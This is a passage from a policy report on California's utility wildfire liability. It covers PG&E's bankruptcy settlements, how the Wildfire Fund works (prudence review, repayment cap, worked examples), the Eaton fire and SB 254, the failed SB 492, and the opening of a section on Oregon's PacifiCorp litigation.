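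Survivors have continued to press for the unpaid part of their settlement awards. Vasek (2026), in *Newsom signs law to help Camp Fire survivors seek full settlement awards*, reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed a bill that September requiring the commission to recommend by January 2028 how utilities could make up the shortfall. The version the Senate committee examined in June ruled out charging ratepayers, which would leave shareholders to pay. PG&E could pay voluntarily, but a state order to pay would probably conflict with the federal court's decision that the company owes nothing more.

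### Shareholders, lenders and managers

PG&E's lenders did far better than the fire victims. ElevenFlo reports that PG&E had borrowed about $24 billion before the bankruptcy and either repaid this debt in full or left it in force. However, PG&E's *Confirmation Hearing Notice* (2020) classed one group of senior notes as "impaired", which in bankruptcy law means that the plan altered the holders' rights.

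The shareholders kept their shares, but PG&E issued so many new ones, to the trust and to new investors, that the old holders' stake shrank to about a quarter of the company. They had about 530 million shares, and the trust's 477 million made up 22% of the new total. A shareholder who held on throughout lost almost 90%, as the share price fell from nearly $70 before the October 2017 fires to about $9 when PG&E left bankruptcy.

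PG&E's chief executive, Geisha Williams, resigned two weeks before the filing. The next chief executive, Bill Johnson, retired the day before the plan took effect. The company replaced most of its board in 2019 and again when it left bankruptcy. PG&E also gave the Fire Victim Trust its right to sue former directors and officers over the fires. The trust settled those claims for $117 million in 2022, and 15% of the net sum went to the lawyers who had brought them.

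Prosecutors had meanwhile taken the Camp Fire case to a grand jury. On 16 June 2020, four days before Montali confirmed the plan, PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one count of unlawfully starting the fire, for a total of 85 felony convictions, as ABC10 reported. A summary of the investigation accused the company of "callous disregard" for residents' lives and property, and of putting profits before safety. PG&E replied that it valued public safety above all else. Prosecutors charged no individual managers, and the company's fine was about $3.5 million, close to the legal maximum but far smaller than the civil settlements.

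When the hook broke, PG&E was already on criminal probation for a 2010 gas explosion in San Bruno that killed eight people, according to the National Smokejumper Association's *Utility company officially to blame for massive Northern California fire*. Federal judge William Alsup supervised the probation for five years and repeatedly questioned the company about tree-trimming and inspections. When the probation ended in January 2022, he wrote that PG&E was still a danger to California.

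### How far bankruptcy disciplined PG&E

PG&E's owners did not lose everything in the bankruptcy, although that risk is often said to be how Chapter 11 disciplines a company. At $9 a share, the old shareholders' stake was worth about $4.8 billion on the day PG&E left bankruptcy. Wildfire victims, whose claims ranked above the shareholders', were left with an eventual shortfall of $5.6 billion.

That comparison has limits. In 2020 nobody knew how much the trust would award, and the plan treated $13.5 billion as settling the victims' claims in full. Part of the shares' value also came from new investment and access to the Wildfire Fund. Canceling the old shareholders' stock would not have produced $4.8 billion in cash, though it could have given the trust a larger part of the company. The victims could have voted no to hold out for that, but they would have had to accept more delay than most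 of them wanted.

The owners' retained stake probably affected safety less than it affected fairness. In Shavell's model, a firm values a precaution according to what its owners stand to lose. PG&E's owners lost nearly 90% of the value of their shares, so keeping the remainder would have reduced the value of a precaution to them by only a little over a tenth. Most of that loss came before the filing, because investors expected the company to be liable for the fires and sold their shares. Chapter 11 then somewhat weakened the threat to owners by limiting how much the company would have to pay.

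A harder problem is that the hook wore down over decades. Many of the managers who decided not to inspect it closely had presumably left by 2018, and many of the shareholders who gained from the savings had sold. Neither a lower share price nor a new board could affect them. Whoever owned the shares when the hook broke bore the loss.

Chapter 11 served continuity of service better than it served the other two aims. PG&E kept its workforce, bought electricity and raised new money while creditors argued in court over tens of billions of dollars. It borrowed some of the new money and left bankruptcy with much more debt than before, so its owners had less of their own money at stake in the next disaster.

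Compensation was slow and incomplete, but it might have been more unequal without bankruptcy. If the lawsuits had continued, the first people to win judgments could have collected in full, leaving nothing for later ones. The trust instead paid a family that filed late the same percentage of its claim as one whose lawyer acted quickly. Victims were not treated the same as other classes of creditors, however, since lenders were repaid and insurers received cash. The Office of the Governor of California (2026) has urged legislators to ensure that fire victims are "never again turned into unsecured creditors". Changing victims' rank among creditors would probably require federal legislation, because Congress writes the bankruptcy code, but a state can try to keep the utility out of bankruptcy.

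There is little sign that the bankruptcy quickly made PG&E safer. On 27 September 2020, less than three months after the company left bankruptcy, the Zogg fire killed four people in Shasta County. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Incident Investigation Report* (2022) identified a PG&E distribution line as involved and found violations of safety rules. One fire so soon afterwards is weak evidence about the new management, which had inherited the old network. But the bankruptcy plan did not tie what creditors or shareholders received to the condition of the power lines. Victims of the earlier fires, who held more than a fifth of the shares, would now share the cost of the next fire.

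## How the California Wildfire Fund of 2019 works

In July 2019, while PG&E was still in bankruptcy, the California Legislature passed *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019). The law left strict liability in place and created the Wildfire Fund to reimburse utilities for most of what they pay out after a very large fire. A utility must repay the fund, usually up to a limit, unless it acted prudently.

Lawmakers wanted to protect the finances of companies they called "safe actors". They reasoned that fire liability was raising customers' costs, and that a shared fund would be cheaper than ordinary insurance. Under the law, the state has no duty to pay claims once the fund is empty.

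### Where the money comes from

The law set out two possible funds, and the utilities' response determined which one took effect. One would only have lent utilities money to pay claims. A utility would have repaid the loan in full within six months of its prudence review, then collected from customers whatever the commission allowed. Shareholders would have borne the rest, with no limit.

Under the other version, shareholders had to put in $10.5 billion of their own. In return, a utility would have to repay the fund only if it had been imprudent, and the repayment would be capped. Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), the two large utilities that were not in bankruptcy, committed to this version within the 15 days allowed. PG&E could join only if the commission approved its bankruptcy plan and its new governance, and found that the plan would not, on average, leave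 customers worse off.

The three companies owed $7.5 billion at the start and $300 million a year for ten years. They are not allowed to charge any of it to customers.

| Utility | Share | Initial payment | Yearly payment | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | 64.2% | $4.82 billion | $192.6 million | $6.74 billion |
| Southern California Edison | 31.5% | $2.36 billion | $94.5 million | $3.31 billion |
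| San Diego Gas & Electric | 4.3% | $0.32 billion | $12.9 million | $0.45 billion |

The formula for the split averaged each utility's share of the land in high fire threat districts with its share of the power lines there, then gave a discount to companies that had already invested in prevention. The discount presumably helped SDG&E, which had started such work after its 2007 fires.

The state fixed these percentages in 2019, and a utility's payments do not change if its lines deteriorate or if it buries them. Unlike the well-informed insurer in Shavell's analysis, the fund does not charge a utility less for taking more care. It relies instead on the prudence review and the threat of repayment to encourage it.

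Customers provide the other half of the money through a surcharge on their bills, which raises $902.4 million a year until January 2036. The commission resets the rate each year. In *Decision Adopting Timing and Amount of 2026 Wildfire Fund Non-Bypassable Charge*, Gerstle (2025), a judge at the commission, proposed a 2026 rate of $0.00591 per kilowatt-hour, or about $3 a month for a household that uses 500 kilowatt-hours. The surcharge should bring in about $13.5 billion over 15 years. Customers are expected to contribute $10.5 billion to the fund, so the rest could pay interest if the state borrows against the surcharge to get cash sooner.

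Together the two halves give the fund about $21 billion for claims. By 30 June 2026 the fund had received $14.74 billion, including $9.6 billion from the utilities, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), the state body that oversees it. The state had not yet needed to issue bonds.

The law also required the three companies to make $5 billion of safety investments without the return that shareholders normally earn on new equipment.

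### From a fire to a reimbursement

The fund covers a fire that started after the law took effect if the government agency responsible for finding the cause concludes that a utility caused it. Lawmakers later added fires that a utility is accused of causing, if the utility settles a claim and a court approves the dismissal of the case.

Victims and their insurers claim against the utility in the ordinary way, rather than against the fund, and the utility negotiates and pays. The fund's administrator, the California Earthquake Authority, then checks whether each settlement was a reasonable business decision. Without such a check, a utility spending the fund's money would have little reason to bargain.

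The check is more specific for insurers. Suppose an insurer has paid a homeowner $1 million and brings a subrogation claim for the full amount. If the utility settles for $400,000 (40%) or less, the administrator must accept the settlement in all but exceptional cases. If the utility settles for more, the administrator must find that the facts justified the higher amount, and the insurer must give up the rest of its claim. The fund reimburses a final court judgment in full. The 40% threshold was well below the roughly 55% that insurers obtained from PG&E in bankruptcy the same year.

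The fund pays only when claims against one utility exceed a threshold, normally $1 billion in a calendar year across all its fires. Utilities used to buy insurance for part of the claims below that threshold. Since 2023 PG&E has instead paid such claims from a reserve that its customers finance. Its shareholders contribute 5% of the claims, up to $50 million a year, according to PG&E's *Kincade and Dixie AB 1054 Wildfire Cost Review and Recovery FAQs* (2025). The reserve pays without the commission first reviewing whether PG&E acted prudently. Customers therefore bear almost all of the first $1 billion even if PG&E was careless.

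For claims above the threshold, the administrator should reimburse the utility within 45 days of approving a settlement, where practicable. The money covers all kinds of damages, including emotional distress and the cost of fighting the fire.

A utility that has drawn on the fund must apply for a prudence review after resolving the claims, although the administrator can demand an application earlier. The commission has 12 months to issue a proposed decision and can take another six for good cause. The utility does not have to repay costs the commission approves, but it must repay any disallowed costs within six months. The fund has a claim on the utility's revenues to secure repayment, but this ranks behind the claims of the company's lenders.

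### The safety certificate and the burden of proof

The 2019 law changed both the prudence test that SDG&E had failed in 2017 and the burden of proof.

The commission now asks whether the utility's conduct "related to the ignition" matched what a reasonable utility would have done in good faith with the information available at the time. Reasonable conduct includes a range of acceptable practices, and the utility need not have chosen the best one. The commission may also let the utility recover part of the cost from customers because wind, heat or dry air made the damage worse. It made no such allowance for the wind in SDG&E's 2007 fires.

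One difficulty is whether "available" information includes data that a company has but hasn't retrieved. In 2007, SDG&E had fault data at its substations that nobody retrieved in time. A company could argue that it did not have this information, and a customer group could answer that the company could have read it. The wording of the test supports either argument.

The burden of proof depends on whether the utility held a safety certificate when the fire started. The California Legislature (2025) listed the 2019 law's main safety requirements in findings drafted for a later bill. A utility needs an approved plan for reducing fire risk and a board safety committee with relevant experience. It must tie executives' pay to each year's safety performance, and its board must report to the commission on safety. Every year, the state also assesses the utility's safety culture, meaning how its managers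 and workers treat safety in practice.

A utility without a certificate must prove that it probably acted reasonably. If it has a certificate, the commission presumes that it did unless a challenger, such as a customer group, creates "serious doubt" about its conduct. The utility must then dispel that doubt and prove that it acted reasonably.

The value of this presumption depends on how much evidence is needed to create serious doubt, and the law does not define that. The presumption would make little difference if a challenger needed only an official finding that the utility's broken equipment caused the fire. It would protect utilities far more if a challenger had to identify a particular mistake, because the company holds most of the inspection records and employs most of the witnesses.

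A certificate is also weak evidence that the lines are safe, because it depends largely on plans and management arrangements. PG&E held one during both fires that have so far led to payments from the fund, while it was still on criminal probation.

The presumption does not resolve the utilities' long-standing complaint that they can be held liable without fault and then not be allowed to recover the costs from customers. PG&E still warns investors that the commission may refuse recovery even when a court holds the company liable under inverse condemnation.

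### The limit on repayment

A utility that loses its prudence review does not necessarily repay everything it drew. Its repayment is the smaller of two amounts:

min(D, 0.20 × E − R)

D is the cost the commission disallowed, E is the shareholders' investment in the utility's network of lines and substations, and R is what the utility has already repaid, or still owes, for other disallowed costs over three years. PG&E calculates that its cap would be $4.7 billion on 2025 figures, which implies that its shareholders have about $23.5 billion invested in the network.

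The cap originally depended on the size of the utility's network in the year the commission disallowed the costs. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 254, bases it on the network's size in the year the fire started, so growth during the claims and hearings no longer raises the cap. For fires that start after 19 September 2025, a separate account replaces the original fund, and a utility can subtract its contributions to that account from what it must repay.

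Since the cap covers three years, it could protect a company that fails repeatedly. A utility that had repaid the maximum for a fire caused by its imprudence would owe the fund nothing more for another such fire in the same three years. It would still have to pay its share of the first layer of claims and any fines.

The cap does not apply if the administrator finds that the utility showed "conscious or willful disregard of the rights and safety of others", which is much harder to establish than imprudence. It also does not apply if the utility fails to keep a valid safety certificate, or once the fund has closed. Losing the certificate would therefore both remove the presumption of prudence and expose shareholders to unlimited repayment. That makes refusing a certificate a powerful threat, but one the state would hesitate to carry out.

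### An $8 billion fire, with and without prudence

Suppose PG&E's equipment had started a fire in the spring of 2025 that led to $8 billion in claims. Assume the company held a safety certificate, had no other large fire that year, and had made no recent repayments that would lower its cap. Assume also that the fund had enough money.

The first $1 billion comes from PG&E's customer-financed reserve, with $50 million from shareholders. The fund reimburses the other $7 billion. Neither payment depends on whether PG&E acted prudently. If the commission later finds that it did, PG&E repays nothing. If the commission finds that PG&E was imprudent and disallows the whole $7 billion, PG&E repays $4.7 billion and the fund absorbs the other $2.3 billion.

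| Who pays in the end | Prudent | Imprudent, cap applies | Imprudent, cap lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E's shareholders | $0.05 billion | $4.75 billion | $7.05 billion |
| PG&E's ratepayers, through the reserve | $0.95 billion | $0.95 billion | $0.95 billion |
| Wildfire Fund | $7 billion | $2.3 billion | Nothing |

About half of the fund's share comes from the customers of all three utilities and half from their shareholders, so Edison's owners help pay for PG&E's fires. But those contributions are the same whether or not a particular fire happens, so they give PG&E no extra reason to prevent it.

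The commission can also disallow only part of the cost. If it disallowed half of the $7 billion, PG&E would repay $3.5 billion, which is below the cap. Above about two-thirds, the cap applies, and disallowing more does not increase what shareholders pay.

Shavell's rule allows a rough estimate of how these terms affect incentives. Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of this fire from 2% to 1%, which makes it worth $80 million a year to society. Suppose also that the commission would consider PG&E imprudent without the precaution and prudent with it. PG&E's shareholders could then expect to lose $95 million a year without the precaution (2% of $4.75 billion) and $500,000 with it (1% of $50 million). The precaution would be worth $94.5 million a year to them, slightly more than its value to society.

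If the commission would find PG&E prudent with or without the precaution, the precaution only reduces the shareholders' expected loss from $1 million a year to $500,000, so it is worth $500,000 a year to them. For a fire of this size, a lenient or poorly informed review would weaken the incentive far more than the cap does.

The cap matters more for larger fires. If the damage were $30 billion, the same precaution would be worth $300 million a year to society, but still at most $94.5 million to PG&E's shareholders. These figures are illustrative and leave out criminal penalties, managers' fear for their jobs, and the fall in the share price that can follow a big fire long before any review.

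### Payments for the Kincade and Dixie fires

By the end of June 2026 the fund had paid $1.13 billion, all of it to PG&E for two fires. The Kincade fire began in Sonoma County in October 2019 after a cable broke on a transmission line. The Dixie fire began in Plumas County in July 2021 when a Douglas fir fell onto a smaller line. It burned about 960,000 acres. The California Catastrophe Response Council reports the following figures.

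| | Kincade, 2019 | Dixie, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings destroyed | 374 | 1,311 |
| Claims PG&E expects to pay | $1.325 billion | $2.15 billion |
| Date PG&E's payments reached $1 billion | February 2025 | June 2024 |
| Paid by the fund by June 2026 | $127.6 million | $1,006.3 million |
| Set aside by the fund for further payments | $2.4 million | $143.7 million |

The fund's contribution to the Kincade claims is small because PG&E was in bankruptcy when the fire started, and the law limits the fund to 40% of a claim for such fires. Claims above the threshold should come to about $325 million, so the fund expects to pay $130 million and PG&E has to get the rest from other sources.

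The fund paid nothing for almost five years after its creation, because PG&E had to pay $1 billion of claims for a fire before the fund could reimburse it. The last settlements for the Kincade Fire should come in 2026, around seven years after the fire. The fund may have helped victims indirectly, by reassuring lenders that PG&E would stay solvent, but it could not speed up claims that the company was still negotiating.

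Neither fire put much strain on the fund. The $1.13 billion is less than 8% of what the fund had received by June 2026, but claims from the 2025 Eaton fire alone could exhaust the fund.

### The first prudence review under the new test

On 14 November 2025 PG&E asked the commission to approve its costs from both fires (application A.25-11-001). It was the first application in which a utility relied on a safety certificate and the presumption of prudence. The review covered $674 million that the fund had paid by September 2025. PG&E also asked to charge customers $1.59 billion for other costs from claims and lawsuits, and $314 million for repairing its equipment and restoring service.

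PG&E sought much more from customers than the fund paid because both fires happened before the company had its customer-financed reserve. Insurance covered only $430 million of the first $1 billion in Kincade claims and $500 million of the first $1 billion in Dixie claims. PG&E wanted customers to pay most of the remainder, plus about $200 million in legal costs, interest, and the part of the Kincade claims that the fund could not cover.

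A complete refusal would have cost shareholders about $2.6 billion. The repayment cap would not have helped them, because it limits only what a utility returns to the fund, and the fund had paid much less than $4.7 billion. So for a moderate-sized fire, the uninsured first layer can be a larger risk to shareholders than repayment.

PG&E argued that it could not have foreseen either ignition. The Kincade cable broke under a metal clamp, where inspectors could not see it, and a drone inspection less than six months earlier had found no damage. The tree that started the Dixie fire looked healthy, and PG&E's patrols in earlier years had not marked it as a hazard.

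The company also blamed outside events for the scale of the damage. It cited strong winds in the Kincade fire. In the Dixie fire, it cited a bridge closed for repairs, which hampered the response, and an unidentified drone, which forced firefighting aircraft to stop flying too early. The new test lets the commission consider such factors even if it finds some fault in the utility's conduct.

On 13 November 2026, one day short of a year after the application, the commission released a proposed decision that would authorise PG&E to recover costs from both fires. The one-sentence announcement in the CPUC's *New Filings* (2026) gave no amount. The proposal was open for public comment, and the commissioners may adopt, change or reject it. State law normally makes them wait at least 30 days before they vote, so a final decision would come in mid-December at the earliest.

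If the commissioners adopt the proposal, PG&E will presumably also keep the fund's payments for any costs they approve, because both outcomes depend on the same finding that the company acted reasonably. Customers could pay up to about $1.9 billion, based on the figures in the original application.

The proposal shows that a utility can pass the new review and that the deadline works. Under the old review, SDG&E waited 26 months to be refused. The proposal is much weaker evidence that the new review is lenient, because PG&E's account of these fires is more favourable to the utility than the facts the commission found against SDG&E. A utility might have passed the old review too if the break was hidden under a clamp.

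The Dixie fire raises the harder question of what a utility must do after something goes wrong. PG&E knew of a power outage on the line that day, but says it learned of the danger only when a repair worker reached the site, and that he then acted immediately. PG&E also stresses that the new test concerns conduct related to the ignition. On that reading, delays after a fire has started would count for less than they did in the 2017 decision against SDG&E.

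## The Eaton fire of 2025 and the limits of the fund

The Wildfire Fund paid out about $1.1 billion in its first seven years. Claims from Southern California Edison's Eaton fire of January 2025 alone could use up all the money it has left. California's legislature responded that September by closing the original fund to new fires and authorising a second account. A year later, legislators failed to agree on how to change what utilities owe.

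### A line that had been idle since 1971

The Eaton fire began on 7 January 2025 in the hills above Altadena, a suburb near Pasadena. Winds in parts of Southern California exceeded 100 miles per hour, and the region had received almost no rain for nine months. The fire killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 structures.

Suspicion fell on a transmission line that Edison had not used since 1971. Lawyers for the victims allege that a power surge on a nearby active line created a magnetic field that briefly put current back into the idle line. In August 2026 the Los Angeles County Fire Department concluded that electricity had arced on an out-of-service tower and thrown hot metal onto dry vegetation, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Equipment Blamed for Deadly Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026). A few days earlier, Edison's chief executive, Pedro Pizarro, had told investors that "no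 other viable alternatives have appeared".

Edison still disputes that strict liability applies. California's courts extended inverse condemnation to private utilities partly on the premise that their equipment serves the public, and Edison argues that a line idle for so long no longer does. In October 2026 Judge Laura Seigle refused to accept this argument without a trial. She wrote that Edison had cited no legal authority for it, as Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026) reported. She had also refused to decide the question in the insurers' favour. The first trial is due to start in late January 2027.

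If Edison won this point, the owners of burned property would have to prove negligence. A utility would then face a more lenient rule for equipment nobody uses than for equipment its customers depend on, which is hard to defend on safety grounds. Removing an idle line interrupts no one's power, so the only cost is the work, and strict liability gives the company a reason to weigh that cost against the risk of leaving the line up.

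### Why one fire could empty the fund

Edison made the fire eligible for the fund in September 2025, without waiting for the official finding, by settling one claim and obtaining a court-approved dismissal.

Nobody yet knows what the claims will total. Edison had recorded $1.3 billion of losses by March 2026, but it expected more and said it could not estimate a range. The California Catastrophe Response Council lists outside estimates of the insured losses alone that range from $7 billion to almost $23 billion.

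Two other figures allow a rough estimate of the total cost of settling claims. Edison has settled with two insurers for an average of 55 cents on the dollar. The California Earthquake Authority, which administers the fund, puts insurers' subrogation claims at roughly 35–40% of the cost of settling a utility fire. If insured losses were $15.2 billion, insurers would receive about $8.4 billion at 55 cents on the dollar, and all claims together would cost between $21 billion and $24 billion to settle. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for each estimate of insured losses. These totals are this report's inferences, not the forecasters' figures.

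| Source of estimate | Insured losses, Eaton fire | Implied total of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | $7–12 billion | $10–19 billion |
| Verisk | $8–10 billion | $11–16 billion |
| Property Claims Services, as reported | $15.2 billion | $21–24 billion |
| Milliman | $13.7–22.8 billion | $19–36 billion |

The fund held $15.1 billion at the end of June 2026, and later contributions and borrowing should bring its total capacity to the planned $21 billion. After the money paid and reserved for PG&E's two fires, roughly $19.7 billion of that remains for Edison. Edison must also cover the first $1 billion of claims in the usual way, so claims above about $20.7 billion would exhaust the fund. The two lower estimates are below that threshold and the two higher ones reach or exceed it, which fits the administrator's position that exhaustion is a clear possibility but not yet a forecast.

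The administrator does not expect the money to run out within three years, because claims from large fires take so long to settle. The fund had paid Edison nothing by the end of June 2026. In May the administrator and Edison agreed that the fund could advance the company money for early settlements, so that it would not have to delay them or borrow at a higher rate.

The fund's designers had accepted some risk that it would run out early. They set its size at $21 billion to give it a 75% chance of lasting ten years, and they hoped that safety work would make large utility fires rarer in the meantime.

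Edison will eventually face a prudence review. If it loses, the cap on repayment should limit its shareholders' bill to roughly $4 billion, based on the Earthquake Authority's estimate for a company of its size. That would be about a fifth of the damage from a $20 billion fire. Some plaintiffs allege willful misconduct by Edison, which could remove the cap if the administrator agreed.

A repayment by Edison would also come too late to pay for Eaton claims, and would go into the new account for later fires. If the old account ran out before the Eaton claims were paid, Edison would have to pay the rest itself.

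### Senate Bill 254 and the second account

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 254 on 19 September 2025. The law reserved the original account for fires that had already started, and it created a second account of up to $18 billion for later ones. Without that separation, claims from a PG&E fire in 2026 would have drawn on the same money as claims from the Eaton fire. All three large utilities have chosen to take part.

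| Who pays into the new account | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, through a longer surcharge | $9.0 billion | 2036–2045 |
| Shareholders, at $300 million a year | $5.1 billion | 2029–2045 |
| Shareholders, if the account is likely to run out | $3.9 billion | When the administrator requires it |

The new account held no money in mid-2026. The customers' half depends on the commission's approval and will not begin to arrive for another ten years. The state would have to borrow against the future surcharge to pay claims from an early fire.

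The administrator may choose to start collecting if a utility reports a new fire that is likely to need the fund, or if the fund as a whole would otherwise be on course to close. If it has not started collecting by the end of 2028, the account lapses.

Even if the whole $18 billion arrives, it may not last. The Earthquake Authority estimates that a fund would need $36 billion to have a 75% chance of lasting 20 years. In its simulations, even that larger fund has a 5% chance of running out after seven years.

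Senate Bill 254 also requires the utilities to spend $6 billion on fire safety without earning a return for their shareholders. The 2019 law had a similar requirement for $5 billion. Customers pay less for this work because they do not pay a profit on it. But a utility earns nothing extra for doing the work well or quickly, so the requirement depends on regulators to enforce it.

### Insurers, direct payments and lawsuits

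The two insurers' settlements are well above the fund's threshold of 40 cents on the dollar, so the administrator will have to find that the facts justified paying more. Higher settlements also bring the fund closer to exhaustion. On insured losses of $15.2 billion, the difference between 40 and 55 cents on the dollar is about $2.3 billion.

Edison opened a direct payment programme for survivors on 29 October 2025. Homeowners and businesses submit evidence of their losses, with or without a lawyer, and Edison promises to make an offer within 90 days of receiving a complete claim. According to Southern California Edison's *Deadline Nears for Wildfire Recovery Compensation Program*, the company designed the programme with Kenneth Feinberg and Camille Biros, specialists in compensation funds. It also hired the research organisation RAND to check its property valuations.

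Claims came in slowly but steadily. Edison had received 3,200 by late April 2026 and roughly 3,900 by July, when its offers passed $750 million (Insurance Journal, *California Utility Has Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims*, 2026). Southern California Edison (2026) reported that it had paid more than 2,400 claimants by the end of July.

*Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits* (Dixon 2026), an article by RAND researchers, is the fullest assessment. Edison supplied the data but did not pay for the study. The figures run to 1 October, two months before the programme's deadline of 30 November.

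| Direct payment programme, 1 October 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Claims received | 5,000 |
| Offers made | 2,900 |
| Offers accepted | About 80% |
| Average time from a substantially complete claim to an offer | 36 days |
| Average compensation calculated for a destroyed home | $1.95 million |
| Part of that paid by Edison, after insurance | Just over $850,000 |
| Claims made without a lawyer | About 60% |

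This is much faster than a lawsuit. After two earlier Edison fires, Thomas and Woolsey, the parties took more than two years to agree on how to mediate, and years more to work through the claims.

With two months left, however, Dixon estimated that the programme had received claims for only a quarter of the nearly 6,000 properties where a structure was destroyed. By August, more than 32,000 plaintiffs, including some insurers and public bodies, were suing Edison. The 80% acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that the offers would have satisfied everyone, because people who expected a poor offer had less reason to apply.

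Some of the people RAND interviewed thought the offers were reasonable. Others thought the offers were less than a lawsuit might bring for rebuilding, loss of use of a home, or emotional distress. The Earthquake Authority says some lawyers advise clients not to apply to such programmes. Lawyers who work for a percentage of the award may gain from this advice, even if they give it sincerely.

The Earthquake Authority reports that legal costs reduce what survivors of utility fires receive by 25% to 40%, and that claims take four years on average. To leave a homeowner with the same $850,000, a lawsuit would have to produce between $1.13 million and $1.42 million, without accounting for the wait. That amount would be lower if the homeowner recovered legal fees under inverse condemnation. Suing can still make sense for a family that can afford to wait and has large losses that Edison's formula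 undervalues, but a family paying both rent and a mortgage may have to accept less.

### What the state's study proposed

Senate Bill 254 had ordered the Earthquake Authority to study alternatives to the fund, and the study appeared in April 2026. It offered options without choosing one, and estimated how much money several of them would need for a 75% chance of lasting 20 years.

| Option | Who would bear more of the cost | Money needed |
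|---|---|---|
| A larger fund on the present terms | Utility customers, and possibly shareholders | $36 billion |
| A larger fund, with limits on damages | Survivors and local governments too | $29 billion |
| A state backstop for losses above about $4 billion | Everyone who pays sales tax | $11 billion |
| A state insurer covering wildfire damage to homes | Homeowners, through a compulsory policy | $25 billion, plus $12 billion for remaining utility claims |

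The last two options also assume limits on damages. If customers alone paid for the $36 billion fund, the average bill would rise by about $8.50 a month, on top of about $2.50 for the existing fund. Buying reinsurance would cut the initial sum to $11 billion but cost at least $3.5 billion a year in premiums.

Under the backstop, the utilities would jointly pay for losses up to about $4 billion, a level the authority expects fires to exceed about once in ten years. The state would pay the rest. A once-in-a-century fire year would cost about $25 billion, of which the state would pay $21 billion. A temporary half-cent sales tax, similar to one California used after a 1989 earthquake, would repay that in six or seven years.

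Another version would have the state insure utilities directly. Each company would pay a premium, the first part of any loss, and 20% of the remainder up to a cap. The 20% share could give a company a reason to limit the damage from a large fire as well as a small one, but only if shareholders paid it, and the authority leaves open whether they would.

The options for changing liability itself are more contentious. One is to abolish inverse condemnation for utility fires by constitutional amendment. The authority concedes that this might not prevent another bankruptcy, because a utility can also owe enormous sums for negligence. Another is to keep the rule but end punitive damages, limit payments for emotional distress, and base payments for burned trees on the lost value of the land instead of the cost of replanting.

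A third option would abolish subrogation claims against utilities, so that insurers absorbed what they paid their customers. Settlement costs would fall by 35–40%. Insurance premiums would probably rise, but unlike electricity bills, they vary with a home's fire risk, so people in dangerous places would pay more of the cost and have more reason to protect their homes. Utilities, however, would have less reason to prevent the damage insurers pay for, at least in fires too small to reach the utility's repayment cap. Insurers were already withdrawing from high-risk areas and might withdraw further.

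To pay survivors faster, the authority proposed a permanent version of Edison's programme under public control. It would make offers within perhaps 90 to 180 days and pay for help with the paperwork, and anyone who refused an offer could still sue. Public control might address the suspicion that a company accused of starting a fire will undervalue the losses, but the chance of a larger award would still attract survivors to court.

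Finally, the authority estimated that concentrating fire-proofing work on the most exposed communities could reduce the fund's required size from $36 billion to less than $24 billion. In its more ambitious scenario, work on 70% of the state's at-risk buildings would cost $19 billion and cut the risk by 47%. The savings from a smaller fund would not cover that cost by themselves, but the work would also protect homes from fires that utilities did not cause.

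### How Senate Bill 492 failed

Newsom and the utilities spent the summer of 2026 trying to reduce what the utilities owe after a fire. Newsom argued that the existing system was raising electricity prices and could cause another utility bankruptcy. Insurers, consumer groups and many survivors of the Eaton fire opposed him because they expected to bear the costs that the utilities no longer paid.

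In late August, Newsom gave up most of his demands and agreed to a narrower deal with legislative leaders, according to LAist's *California lawmakers strike wildfire deal* (2026). The compromise, Senate Bill 492, did not cap survivors' compensation or their lawyers' percentage fees. It preserved insurers' right to sue utilities but barred private equity firms from investing in those claims, which some funds had done profitably in PG&E's bankruptcy. The Associated Press's *California Legislature to vote on wildfire reforms* (2026) reported that supporters presented the bill mainly as a way to pay survivors faster.

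The utilities' shares fell sharply. On 31 August the chief executives of PG&E and Edison wrote to legislative leaders that their companies had together lost $20 billion in market value in four days, and warned that investment might suffer. Lost Coast Outpost's *Wildfire Liability Bill Dies Without a Vote on Final Day of Session* (2026) reports that the Assembly let the bill die without a vote the next day, the last of the session. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas said the bill did not yet offer the relief or reform that Californians deserved. Jamie Court of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog accused the politicians of abandoning their own deal because the utilities disliked it.

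The $20 billion figure comes from executives who were lobbying at the time, and the compromise did not add that amount to anyone's liability. Investors had probably expected lawmakers to limit what utilities owe, and share prices fell when that did not happen. John Harabedian, who represents Pasadena in the Assembly, similarly said the market had held "false expectations".

But if the figure is even roughly right, it suggests that such limits also benefit shareholders, although utilities often present them as relief for customers. Shareholders would not have lost so much on the news if customers were certain to pay for future fires. Investors still seem to expect to bear a large part of the losses, despite the fund and the cap, and so still have a reason to want safer lines. Some of the fall in the share price may instead reflect a fear of higher borrowing costs, which customers would largely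 pay.

PG&E also deferred about $2 billion of investment. This reduces its shareholders' future income, so it is not merely symbolic. It also puts pressure on lawmakers, who want the grid to expand. The effect on safety depends on which projects PG&E delays.

The bill's failure left the existing rules in place. Edison urged lawmakers to return for a special session before the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Pushing for Wildfire Liability Deal Before Lawmakers Depart* (2026). Newsom, whose term ends in January 2027, had hinted on the eve of the defeat that he was not finished with the subject. The dispute was still unresolved on 27 October, when *Despite lame duck status, Newsom could take a final shot* (Walters, 2026) argued that the governor had time for one more attempt.

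## Verdicts, settlements and liability limits in Oregon, Hawaii and other western states

Other western states have dealt with ruinous utility fires without California's strict liability rule for private utilities or its Wildfire Fund. In Oregon, survivors went to trial to prove that the utility PacifiCorp had been careless, and six years after the fires the case is still under appeal. Hawaiian Electric agreed to settle within a year of the fire that destroyed the town of Lahaina, but took another 20 months to start paying. Utah, Idaho, Wyoming and Montana have passed laws that protect utilities that follow an approved fire plan.

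### The Oregon class action

Strong easterly winds drove fires across Oregon over the Labor Day weekend of 2020. The fires killed 11 people and burned more than 1,560 square miles, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Oregon appellate ruling in PacifiCorp case could jeopardize $1 billion*. PacifiCorp's managers had left the power on despite warnings of extreme fire risk, and live wires fell in wooded areas, according to OPB's *Wildfire survivors pack courtroom for PacifiCorp lawsuit* (2026). PacifiCorp belongs to Berkshire Hathaway, an investment company worth about $1 trillion.

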